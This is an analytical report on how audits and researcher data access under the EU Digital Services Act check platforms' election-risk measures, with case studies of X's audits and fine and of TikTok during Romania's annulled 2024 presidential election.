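Companies publish few figures on whether their election measures work. Their auditors could get such figures, because Article 37 requires companies to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. An auditor could therefore count the fakes a platform missed, which outsiders can only estimate. So far, auditors have mostly checked whether companies followed a documented process.

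### Choosing the auditor and the standard

The company picks an audit firm and signs a contract with it, and the Commission does not have to approve the choice. To protect the auditor's independence, the Act rules out any firm that sold the company other services on the audited matters in the previous twelve months. The firm also may not sell the company such services for twelve months afterwards. No firm may audit the same company under the Act for more than ten years in a row, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

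FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), the audit of X's first year, shows how a firm documents its independence and qualifications. FTI used only staff who had done no work for X Corp in the previous twelve months, and its team included a former regulator and a machine-learning specialist. It did not attach proof of its qualifications because the report might circulate without restriction, and it asked interested readers to write to it instead. These rules do not remove the most common form of dependence, since the firm would like the company to hire it again the next year.

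The company then gives the auditor its benchmarks, including its own definitions of vague legal terms. The auditor draws on them to set the audit criteria, the standards for judging each duty. Holznagel found in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that when EY audited Facebook, it copied the text of the Act as its criteria and added Meta's definitions where they existed. EY and Meta had agreed in their contract that EY would not interpret the law. EY therefore judged whether Facebook handled complaints in a "timely" way by a 72-hour limit that Meta had chosen. Meta also defined posting clearly illegal content "frequently" as at least seven breaches in a year.

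The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the amount of error it tolerates before it reports a breach. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) gives EY's threshold for several duties. A service failed if a control worked properly for less than 95% of the year, or if more than 5% of cases went wrong. This would be a loose standard for election measures. Five per cent of a year is 18 days, so a labelling system could break down for the last two weeks of a campaign and still pass. In that case, EY could fail the service only by using an exception in its threshold for serious lapses that the percentages do not capture.

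### Tests, samples and grades

Auditors can check a company's controls by examining whether a procedure exists and whether staff follow it. They can also run substantive tests of the results, for example by reporting an illegal post and timing the response. Both methods often rely on samples. The Commission's rulebook for auditors requires them to choose samples without interference from the company and in a way that keeps the risk of missing a relevant error low.

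Sekwenz and colleagues compared the sampling in the first 19 audits. EY examined 25 items from groups of more than 250 and 10% of smaller groups, but never fewer than five. If one of the 25 was wrong, it tested at least 15 more. KPMG took larger random samples where it saw more risk. Deloitte mentioned mathematical models without naming them, and in its audit of Zalando it tested a sample of 16 notices from users.

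A sample of 25 can reveal a gross failure but could easily miss a moderate one. If 5% of all cases go wrong, which is the most EY tolerates, 28% of random samples of 25 will contain no errors. An auditor would need about 60 items without an error to be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 5%. EY also bases its positive opinions on other evidence.

For the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35, the rulebook requires the auditor to go beyond checking procedures and analyse whether the company diligently identified and assessed its risks, and whether its measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. If the auditor has reasonable doubts, it must run tests, including tests of algorithms.

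Auditors mostly reviewed the process, according to Holznagel. At YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria and the reasons for each score but does not seem to have calculated any scores itself. It also relied on the reasoning in YouTube's own assessment to conclude that YouTube had properly considered intentional manipulation. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems. This excludes much of what an auditor could usefully examine, because coordinated accounts gain most when the recommender system picks up their posts. Solarova and Pecher (2026), who reviewed audit reports on three duties involving algorithms, write that little is known about how effective current audits are.

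The auditor applies the three levels of opinion to each duty and then to the service as a whole. A negative opinion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor also suggests a timetable for carrying out its recommendations.

Google objected to the rule on overall opinions. In 2025, EY found that Google's five designated services complied with 331 of 352 duties (94%), yet all five received a negative overall opinion. Google reported that it had already fixed 18 of the 21 failures, 11 of them during the audited year. One of Google Maps' failures was that a set of terms was not available in all 24 official EU languages. Google's objection is fair, because the rule gives a missing translation the same weight as a failure to assess election risks. The grades for individual duties are therefore much more informative than the overall opinion.

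### Results of the three rounds

In the first round, in 2024, EY, KPMG and Deloitte audited 17 of the 19 services. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) found that every audit report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative grade. The second round, in 2025, covered 23 services. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one. EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion.

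KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the share of positive grades for individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, the share with comments fell from 17% to 15%, and the share of negative grades fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG audits several of these services itself, so it has an interest in the finding that compliance is improving. The three shares add up to 100% in both years, so they leave out every duty on which an auditor gave no conclusion. If an auditor gives a duty a negative grade one year and no conclusion the next, the figures improve even if the company has changed nothing.

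Auditors gave worse grades on the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 than on other duties, and more often gave no grade at all. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert reviewed all 19 reports from 2024 and found that only X received negative grades on these two articles. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok issued a disclaimer of opinion, meaning they gave no verdict. The other 14 services received positive grades, with or without comments.

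The comments were mostly about paperwork. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to assess a new feature before launch. None identified a feature that the company had failed to assess. Doing so would have required the auditor to define "critical impact" itself.

The table shows how many services received each grade on the risk duties in 2025. KPMG published percentages, and the counts here are the whole numbers that match them.

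| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess risks, Article 34(1) | 7 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Examine how algorithms, moderation and manipulation affect them, Article 34(2) | 9 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Keep the supporting documents, Article 34(3) | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 7 | 10 | 2 | 4 |

Only seven of the 19 services graded on reducing risks (37%) got a clean positive, compared with 79% across all duties. Companies did well only on keeping documents, which is also the easiest duty to check.

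KPMG concludes that companies' risk frameworks have matured, while *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress on elections in the same round. Both can be right, because a company can write better procedures without learning anything new about its effect on elections.

The third round is still incomplete, so it is too early for similar counts. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that checking ages across its whole site would push people to less safe alternatives. FTI therefore judged the substance of a safety decision as well as the paperwork.

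The third round is also the first to cover the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. Gjorgjiev and colleagues expect the code to influence how auditors judge compliance with Articles 34 and 35, though it cannot do so directly at X because X is no longer a signatory.

### X and its two auditors

The Commission opened a formal case against X in December 2023 that included the risk duties. FTI still audited those duties between March and August 2024 and gave negative opinions on two of them.

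FTI Consulting used the September 2023 risk assessment to audit X's compliance with Article 34(2), which requires platforms to examine what influences each systemic risk. The auditor could not tell whether X had considered how manipulation affected any of these risks, because X appeared to have covered manipulation in a separate data assessment. X also lowered many risk scores without explanation. For the sale of illegal goods, it listed five risks and five controls, then halved the score without linking any control to a particular risk.

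X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and it treated this policy only as a way to control risk. FTI objected that leaving the posts up is also a risk, which X had not assessed.

FTI recommended that X assess each of its recommender systems, add manipulation to the main assessment, and cover all current parts of the platform. FTI did not name the missing parts in that last recommendation, but Grok was an obvious candidate. X finished its next assessment on 28 August 2024, one day after receiving FTI's report, so the advice came too late for that year's assessment. X's 2025 assessment also left out Grok.

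Article 35(1) requires platforms to reduce risks. X told FTI that it judged its controls by how much forbidden content users reported after X's own systems had missed it. FTI found no other measure of effectiveness. After several discussions, FTI had the impression that X either did not understand such measures or did not consider them relevant.

X relied entirely on Community Notes to label AI-made images, audio and video. It did not scan for such content automatically, so a fake was not labeled unless users noticed it. FTI recommended that X find and label generated media itself.

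FTI counted ten examples of risk measures in the article, although the Act lists eleven. It judged two met, four partly met and two not met. It lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion on the other two, one of which was testing and adapting recommender systems.

FTI also gave no conclusion on whether X kept the documents behind its risk assessments. FTI had asked for them several times without success. X later replied that it stores all its risk assessments in a dedicated folder, which does not explain why FTI never received the supporting documents.

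FTI was more willing than other firms to draw conclusions, but its methods on these duties were similar. It relied on public information, written statements, internal documents and interviews. It did not report sampling posts to see how many fakes carried a note. FTI did not discuss a particular election in either of its negative findings, although the audited year included the European Parliament election of June 2024.

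X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) followed a month later. X had repaired its contact pages and expanded its explanation of how it recommends posts. It refused to act on FTI's recommendations under Articles 34(2) and 35(1), saying it would wait for the outcome of the Commission's investigation because the decision might conflict with FTI's findings. In the field for alternative measures, X wrote "Not applicable". The Commission might well interpret the duties differently from FTI, but it is hard to see how any decision could make it wrong to measure whether a control works or to look for unmarked fakes.

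X hired BDO for its second-year audit. According to Albert, only X and AliExpress changed auditors among the 19 services with two published rounds. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit rules require it periodically because a long relationship can make an auditor less independent. But X replaced the only firm that had criticised its risk management with one it could expect to stay silent on the subject.

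In the audit report X published, BDO gave no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1). It graded 51 of the 75 requirements and found them all positive or positive with comments. For the remaining 14, X reported no relevant case during the period, so BDO looked only at the design of the procedures. One of these was the duty to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content. It seems unlikely that a network of X's size had no such user in ten months.

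BDO gave a negative overall opinion although it found no breaches. It explained that the opinion would have been positive with comments without the ten provisions. EY had the same problem at Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion. A reader who compared only the overall opinions would think BDO was as critical of X as FTI was.

### Why auditors stay silent during investigations

BDO, EY, KPMG and Deloitte all belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition of audit firms. According to Albert, the group's position paper advises auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating, on the grounds that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. BDO added that it lacked enough information about the criteria behind the Commission's case against X to design proper tests.

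An auditor's disclaimer can extend far beyond the subject of the investigation that prompted it, because Articles 34 and 35 cover every systemic risk at once. When KPMG declined to judge whether TikTok had met its risk duties in 2024, the Commission's open cases concerned matters such as addictive design and the protection of minors. The Commission did not open its case on TikTok and elections until that December, after the Romanian vote. Investigations of other subjects had therefore left TikTok's election measures without an outside opinion.

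Holznagel argues that these gaps have no legal basis. Article 37 tells auditors to assess compliance and contains no exception for duties under investigation. EY skipped 14 provisions at Facebook, and KPMG skipped six at TikTok. Holznagel considers three possible justifications and rejects them all:

- Sensitive information would justify blacking out parts of the public report, but not skipping the audit.
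- A company's refusal to cooperate could justify a gap, but EY stated that Meta had cooperated fully.
- A company's right not to incriminate itself is limited, and no auditor relied on it.

Holznagel also thinks an open investigation should lead to more testing. Under the rulebook, auditors must run tests when they have reasonable doubts, and outside signs of a problem can raise such doubts. The Commission opening a case would seem to be such a sign.

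The auditors can point to another rule, which requires them to explain when they cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance. The dispute is about whether the possibility that someone else holds relevant evidence is enough to prevent a conclusion. If it were, auditors could rarely conclude anything, because a regulator, a journalist or a former employee might always know more. The auditors' argument for not reaching a conclusion is stronger once the Commission has issued preliminary findings, because they then know that contrary evidence exists.

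Albert suspects that the unstated reason is liability. If an auditor approves a company's election measures and the Commission later fines the company over them, the auditor could face legal claims or damage to its professional standing. FTI addressed this risk by stating in its report that its opinion did not prejudge any Commission proceedings. The statement makes clear that the two judgements are separate, though it may not protect a firm from being sued.

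Auditors' caution is easier to justify on the risk duties in general, because there are no agreed benchmarks for them. BDO warns that different acceptable ways of measuring can produce materially different results. Platforms can also object when an auditor brings its own standard. FTI recommended a technical standard for checking users' ages, and X replied that following it would mean collecting personal data that the Act does not require it to collect.

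Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective if auditors interpreted the law themselves. He sees this as an advantage, because disagreement among auditors, companies and regulators could gradually settle what the duties mean. But an auditor who takes a position risks losing the client, while everybody shares the benefit of a clearer standard. Auditors will therefore probably keep waiting unless the Commission tells them that a disclaimer is not acceptable. As of December 2025, it had not formally addressed the question.

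### What a sample of 100,000 videos can show

Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of AI-made political videos Plaza, the invented video app, labels. If one video in 1,000 on Plaza is of this kind, a random sample of 100,000 will contain about 100 of them, and usually between 80 and 120. If 33 of the 100 carry a label, the best estimate is that Plaza labels 33%. The 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* videos is:

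margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.33 and *n* = 100, the margin is about 9 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 24% and 42%. Larger samples narrow the range slowly:

| Videos sampled | AI-made political videos found | Margin if a third have labels |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 25 | ±18 points |
| 100,000 | 100 | ±9 points |
| 400,000 | 400 | ±5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | ±3 points |

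The sample of 100,000 can distinguish a platform that labels a third of these videos from one that labels two-thirds, but it cannot show an improvement from 33% to 40% in a year, because the difference between two such samples has a margin of error of about 13 points.

At one minute per video, a reviewer would need about 1,670 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. If a detector worked as well on videos as the one in the Canadian election study did on images, it would catch 78 of the 100 AI-made videos and wrongly flag up to about 1,000 real ones, leaving reviewers only about 1,100 videos to check. But the 22 it missed would probably include the most convincing fakes. Plaza's own software may have missed those too, in which case the estimate of Plaza's labelling rate would be too high.

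Finding no faults in a sample is weaker evidence than it seems. If a share *p* of all items has a fault, the chance that *n* random items are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An auditor who checks 100 AI-made political videos and finds a label on every one can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that Plaza leaves fewer than about 3% of such videos unlabelled. With 25 items, EY's usual sample size, a clean result is still consistent with a fault rate of about 11%. If the auditor drew those 25 at random from all of Plaza's videos, there would be only a 2.5% chance that the sample included any AI-made political videos.

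A simple random sample of videos is also as likely to include one that nobody watched as one that reached millions. If Plaza users upload 200 million videos a year, a sample of 100,000 has a one in 2,000 chance of including the fake vote-buying clip. The auditor could instead sample views, so that a video's chance of selection rises with its audience. If Plaza has 20 billion views in the period and two million are of the clip, a sample of 100,000 views would include the clip about ten times.

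The auditor can also check documents, by reading Plaza's labelling policy, confirming that a team is responsible for it, and comparing the reported number of labels with the logs. TikTok's figure of 75.7 million labelled videos could pass all these checks even if TikTok missed most of the AI content on its service. But document checks can find faults that a sample cannot, such as a risk assessment that leaves out a chatbot.

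Sampling videos would also reveal little about coordinated accounts, because the evidence is in the connections between them. Holznagel suggests that auditors test a platform's protections by trying to get past them. For example, an auditor could run a small network of test accounts that like one another's harmless posts, and record how long the platform takes to detect them.

### Two proposed methods

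Some companies already use random samples for their own purposes. Snapchat draws one every day to estimate how much content breaks its rules, with a margin of error of 5 points, and YouTube uses samples to estimate the share of violating videos that its systems miss. Sekwenz and colleagues want auditors to use similar samples for each systemic risk and combine them with legal content analysis, which classifies texts or videos by written legal criteria.

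The auditor first defines the risk and the material it will study, for example political content in one country's languages during the weeks before an election. It then divides this material into groups, such as videos, images and comments, and draws a random sample from each. Ideally, it samples once from everything users upload, to learn which fakes arrive, and again from what remains after moderation, to learn which ones voters can see.

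Auditors should collect data during the campaign, before posts become unavailable. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research on Twitter in which about 2% of posts became unavailable each month. At that rate, an auditor who started ten months after a vote could miss nearly a fifth of the posts, perhaps including the most harmful ones.

Next, at least two people classify each item independently, using a codebook of criteria for that risk. The auditor calculates how much more often they agree than they would by chance, and a team of experts settles the disagreements. Readers can then see how much of the result depends on personal judgement, which current audit reports do not show.

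Sekwenz and colleagues have not yet tried their full method on a platform, and it has practical limits. Dividing the sample by country, language and format leaves some groups too small to support any conclusion. If an auditor spread the 100,000 Plaza videos evenly over 27 member states, it would find about four AI-made political videos in each. Concentrating on countries with an election that year would work better. Elections also need their own codebook, because most misleading political content breaks no law.

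Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Click, Branch, Audit*, address the judgement part of the problem with a decision tree that runs in a web browser. They designed it for risks to fundamental rights. It takes the user through eight steps:

1. Check whether the DSA applies.
2. Describe the service and its context.
3. Divide it into subsystems, such as the recommender system or moderation.
4. Identify who is affected, including people who do not use the service.
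5. For each right, decide whether the subsystem interferes with it and whether the interference is justified.
6. Rate the harm by its severity, duration and reversibility.
7. Export a report.
8. Show the results as a diagram.

If someone used a platform's image generator to make a fake sexual image of a candidate, the auditor would have to record which right the tool affects, whether the platform has a legal basis or legitimate aim for allowing it, and why the harm got its score. X's halved risk score for illegal goods would also have needed a written reason.

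The team improved the tool in workshops with 4, 11 and 20 participants. It also had an AI model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, fill in the tool for a scenario with AI-made sexual images while playing different roles. The model rated most harms as less serious when playing a platform's compliance staff than in the other roles. On consumer protection, it found no infringement when playing an independent auditor but a serious one when playing a campaign group. The team stresses that these results are synthetic, not empirical evidence. They illustrate how the tool would record a disagreement, but real auditors and campaigners might disagree about other things.

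The decision tree and the sampling method would work best together. The tree helps auditors decide which harms matter and explain their ratings, but they would still need a sample to find out how many fakes voters saw during an election.

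## What outside researchers can see

The DSA also provides for checks by people whom the companies do not pay. Article 39 requires every very large service that shows advertisements to keep a public archive of them. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get other data. Under paragraph 12, they can ask a company for data already public on its service, such as posts and view counts. Under paragraph 4, academics can ask a national regulator to obtain internal data for them. A researcher with good data on Plaza, the invented video app, could show within weeks that Plaza took five days to label the fake clip, long before the audit report came out.

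### Access to public data

To get public data, a researcher must be independent of commercial interests, be able to protect personal data, and use the data to study systemic risks in the EU. The platform decides whether a researcher meets these conditions.

TikTok and YouTube are accepting a larger share of researchers' applications for data access. Between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, TikTok's acceptance rate rose from 34% to 76% and YouTube's from 33% to 61%, according to *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026). Researchers who reported their experiences to a tracking project waited an average of 13 days for YouTube, 32 for TikTok and 69 for X, and 69 days is longer than many election campaigns. These averages are based on only 3, 13 and 17 applications, respectively.

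In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta did not give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025)). Six weeks later, it took stronger action against X.

### X's €120 million fine

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches involving its verification badge, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers. It was the first fine under the DSA. Anyone could buy the blue badge without X meaningfully checking who they were, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). This matters for elections because the operator of a fake network could buy badges to make its accounts look genuine.

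*What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) points out that the Commission rarely discloses the evidence in its cases. But the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives published the X decision in January 2026. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the part on researchers' access to data, which accounted for €40 million of the fine. For five months after the duty to provide access took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees who handled the requests, all part-time. Researchers could buy equivalent access for $5,000 a month.

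The decision also settles several points that had allowed platforms to turn researchers away. Access must be free, and applicants for public data need not work at a university or live in the EU. X had turned down projects that were not "directly and exclusively" about risks in the EU, or that studied how people misuse X instead of how X works. The Commission rejected both grounds. Researchers can therefore compare a network's activity across countries, including some outside the EU, if this helps explain the risk to European elections. Platforms also may not use their terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping (using software to copy what users can see).

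*The X Fine Highlights Europe's Growing Regulatory Overreach* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, objects that the badge charge punishes a company for changing its product. That worry is reasonable, because X had changed the badge's meaning openly. The objection is much weaker against the data charge, because the Act explicitly states the duty behind it. Keller's *The EU's Fine Against X Is Not About Speech or Censorship* calls the legal requirements that X broke "pretty basic". X and its owner, Elon Musk, have challenged the fine in the EU's General Court.

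On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the archive and data access (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). X promised to:

- make the archive faster and easier to search, publish more information about each advertisement, and let researchers' software query it;
- screen researchers' applications faster and give eligible researchers free access;
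- state in its terms that eligible researchers may scrape public data without breaking their contract.

X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to make the changes and must then submit an outside audit of them. The European Board for Digital Services had found X's plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points that X must consider.

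Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, note that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them. Dropping the ban on scraping does not stop X from blocking scrapers by technical means. They want the auditor to compare the data researchers receive with what users see, because the auditor would learn little from only confirming that an application form exists.

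### What research interfaces leave out

In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran Instagram and TikTok accounts that posed as users interested in politics during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They recorded more than 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended to these accounts, then looked for the same posts in the interfaces that Meta and TikTok provide for researchers. They found about 50% of the Instagram posts and 75% of the TikTok posts.

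The Instagram figure is probably out of date. It matches the share of posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which was Meta's cut-off for full access during much of the study. Meta has since lowered the cut-off to 100 followers, a level that would have excluded only 2.5% of the posts.

TikTok's gap is harder to close because it probably consists mostly of posts that no longer exist. When the researchers checked again on 4 March 2025, only 77% of the posts were still online. The figure was 54% for political posts and 79% for the others. Many of the missing posts had already reached large audiences, and at least 7% had more than a million views. The researchers could not tell how many posts TikTok removed and how many users deleted. TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything no longer available through its interface. A researcher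 who saved a fake through the interface before TikTok removed it would therefore have to delete the copy.

Delays matter most just before a vote. New videos can take 48 hours to appear in TikTok's research interface, and posts by new accounts can take four days to appear in Meta's. If Plaza had Meta's delay, researchers might not see a new account's post from 2 October until 6 October, the day after the election. Neither interface includes livestreams or posts that vanish after 24 hours.

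Researchers also get less information about the posts they can find. For one Instagram post, Meta sent 236 data fields to the user's browser but offered researchers 100. Bekavac and Mayer guessed from the names of the missing fields that some indicate whether Meta had detected AI content or limited how far a post could spread. Without these fields, researchers cannot use the interface to measure how often a platform labels AI-generated content and would have to inspect posts one by one.

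### One request for TikTok's internal data

Researchers could first apply for platforms' internal data in late October 2025, after the Commission had set out the procedure in a delegated act, a law that fills in the details of the DSA. They apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The regulator in the platform's country makes the final decision. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

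Applicants must belong to a research institution and promise to publish their results free of charge. They may study systemic risks or a platform's measures against them, so they can examine the same issues as an auditor. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes but must propose an alternative.

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were part of a team of one lawyer and two computer scientists at two Dutch universities. The team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, to study how paid influencers and livestreams had spread political content on the platform during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably supply, and for internal data such as the posts users had reported and the rules moderators followed.

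The research team applied to the Dutch regulator, but its assessment was only a non-binding opinion. The Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) gives the reasons. The team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers, because some of their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. It had provided too little information about its independence from commercial interests and its data security. It had also not justified the data and period it requested, or explained how it would publish results without exposing personal data.

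The refusal took almost four months, and most of the reasons concerned documentation, so it gives little evidence of what TikTok would have handed over. Goanta and Iamnitchi partly blame themselves, because they treated the request like a grant application rather than a legal procedure and filed it before the regulators published guidance.

Regulators had received 49 applications for vetted researchers to access platform data by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). They had not approved any by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

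Better applications would solve only part of the problem. A policy paper by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin points out that researchers have to specify the data they want without knowing what a platform collects. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Klinger and colleagues found that only a few contained meaningful information. Applicants must also show that they have funding, but funders usually want to know that the data will be available.

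### The evidence needed to find a network

The table shows what evidence each route could give a researcher who wanted to prove that one group controlled the several hundred accounts that pushed the Plaza clip.

| Evidence | Public data and advertising archive | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Times of posts and comments | Yes, while the posts are online | Yes |
| Account creation dates | Only if Plaza displays them | Yes |
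| Shared devices and internet addresses | No | Yes, if the regulator approves |
| Logs of what the recommender system showed to whom | No | Yes, if the regulator approves |
| Removed posts and banned accounts | No | Yes, if Plaza has kept them |
| Payments for promotion | Only for declared advertisements | Only if Plaza handled the payment |

Comment times alone can mislead. If two unconnected accounts comment on the same ten videos, each at a random moment in a 16-hour day, the chance that both comment on a given video within a minute of each other is about 2 in 960. The chance that they do so on at least three of the ten is about one in a million. But among 100 million pairs of accounts with ten videos in common, about 100 pairs would match this closely by accident. Real supporters who receive the same notification would match far more often.

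A shared device would be much stronger evidence than matching comment times, although family members may also share one. The recommendation logs would show how much of the clip's audience came from the ranking system after the fake likes arrived. So far, researchers have had to rely on the company's own account of this evidence.

Public data is enough to find a network that is careless or openly impersonates someone. Democracy Reporting International found hundreds of fake party and candidate accounts that way. A daily list of the most viral posts in each EU country could help researchers find less obvious cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Reality check and a special present* (2025) reports that several organisations asked platforms including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube for such a list. It would have shown researchers that the Plaza clip was spreading, even if they had never heard of it.

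### Chatbots and private conversations

Public data gives outside researchers almost nothing on chatbots, except for Grok's replies to posts on X, which anyone can read. Researchers can ask an ordinary chatbot their own questions and count the mistakes, but they can't see how many voters asked the same thing. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer about postal voting 5% of the time, it misinforms 100 people when 2,000 ask and 10,000 when 200,000 ask.

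The internal route could supply the missing number without letting anyone read the conversations. A researcher could ask OpenAI, whose duties for ChatGPT begin in January 2027, to run an agreed classifier over its logs and return only totals by country, language and topic. Anthropic has already published the share of Claude conversations that concern elections, so companies can produce such totals. The researcher would need to check the classifier, perhaps on conversations that volunteers donate. The request might fail if the designated service doesn't include ordinary chats without a web search.

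AlgorithmWatch requested data on chatbots on 17 February 2024, before that year's European Parliament election. Researchers were supposed to be able to request platforms' internal data from that day, but the detailed rules took another 20 months.

When the rules finally took effect, the group applied again, this time for data about the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes tests from September 2025 in which several of these summaries still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, months after he had left office. Google had said that it would not show them for news or politics. The group asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read only the summary. The data would not measure how often the summaries are wrong, but it would show how many people never reach a page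 that might correct a wrong answer. No request had been approved by mid-September 2026, so this one had not produced data either.

### Privacy and security

Platforms have argued that their data is too sensitive to share and that researchers would handle it carelessly. The fear has a precedent in Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. But the argument is weak for public data, which platforms sell. Anyone could buy access to X's posts for $5,000 a month, so X could hardly claim that they were too sensitive to share with researchers.

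The objection is much stronger for internal data. Device records could expose an anonymous dissident, and chatbot logs contain political opinions that people have shared with nobody else. Goanta and Iamnitchi, despite their rejection, write that they would be disappointed if such data came without strict safeguards.

Researchers often don't need the most dangerous details. To find a network of accounts, for example, they need to know that 300 accounts share a device, but a random code can replace the device's real identifier. Security is harder to protect this way, because a paper that explains exactly how a platform detects fake accounts would also help the people who run them.

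A common safeguard is to let researchers analyse data only inside a closed computing environment. If the platform runs that environment, it can watch the investigation. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) reports that TikTok can monitor everything non-academic researchers do in its environment, and that its employees check the results of larger queries before releasing them. A regulator or university could run the environment instead, which would protect users without showing the platform what the researchers were looking for.

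## TikTok and the annulled Romanian election

The Dutch research team that asked for TikTok's internal data wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote, though polls taken between 30 October and 5 November had put him below 1%. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election over a social media campaign. According to International IDEA's *Romania* (2024), Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off.

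### Twenty-three days

Romanian institutions had to decide whether the election was valid, and the European Commission whether TikTok had broken the DSA. The dates in the table come mainly from Albert's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (2024) and the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), an advisory report by the Council of Europe's constitutional lawyers.

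| Date (2024) | Romanian institutions | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | First round of the election | – |
| 28 November | Court orders a recount | – |
| 29 November | – | Requests information from TikTok |
| 2 December | Court confirms the result | – |
| 4 December | President declassifies intelligence notes | – |
| 5 December | – | Orders TikTok to preserve data |
| 6 December | Court annuls the election | – |
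| 17 December | – | Opens formal proceedings against TikTok |

The order of 5 December obliged TikTok to keep data on the risks its service posed to national elections in the EU between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025. Euronews (2024) reported that the order covered votes in Romania, Croatia, Austria, Greece and Germany, and included internal documents on the recommender system and paid political promotion. Political posts often disappear within months, so the order probably saved evidence that the Commission could not have recovered later. The order had no bearing on whether the Romanian vote should stand. In *Commission, online platforms and civil society increase monitoring during Romanian elections* (2024), the European Commission called that a matter for the Romanian authorities and people.

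According to the European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the case opened on 17 December covers TikTok's recommender system, especially its exposure to coordinated or automated manipulation, and TikTok's policy on political advertisements and paid political content. For both, the Commission is also examining whether TikTok dealt with the regional and linguistic aspects of national elections.

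### Accounts, volunteers and gifts

The public knows about the campaign largely through the declassified notes. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 dated back as far as 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November. The organisers used a Telegram channel to give supporters ready-made videos and tell them which hashtags and emoji to use. They also explained how to re-record and alter a clip so that TikTok would treat it as original.

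On 28 November, TikTok gave the Romanian authorities its own figures, which suggest that many of the participants were genuine. It found 1,183 accounts that used the hashtag #CG11 in all their videos. Only 76 of them, about 6%, existed solely to promote Georgescu, and TikTok linked most of the others to real people who posted voluntarily. Another 83 accounts had posted 2,912 comments with a set string of emoji and the candidate's name. Georgescu's official account wrote 23% of those comments.

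The intelligence service also reported that the accounts in the network did not share internet addresses, and took this as a sign that somebody had tried to hide the connection between them. That may be right, but 25,000 real supporters using their own phones would also have separate addresses. The service would have needed other evidence, such as shared devices or payment records, to distinguish a disguised network from real supporters.

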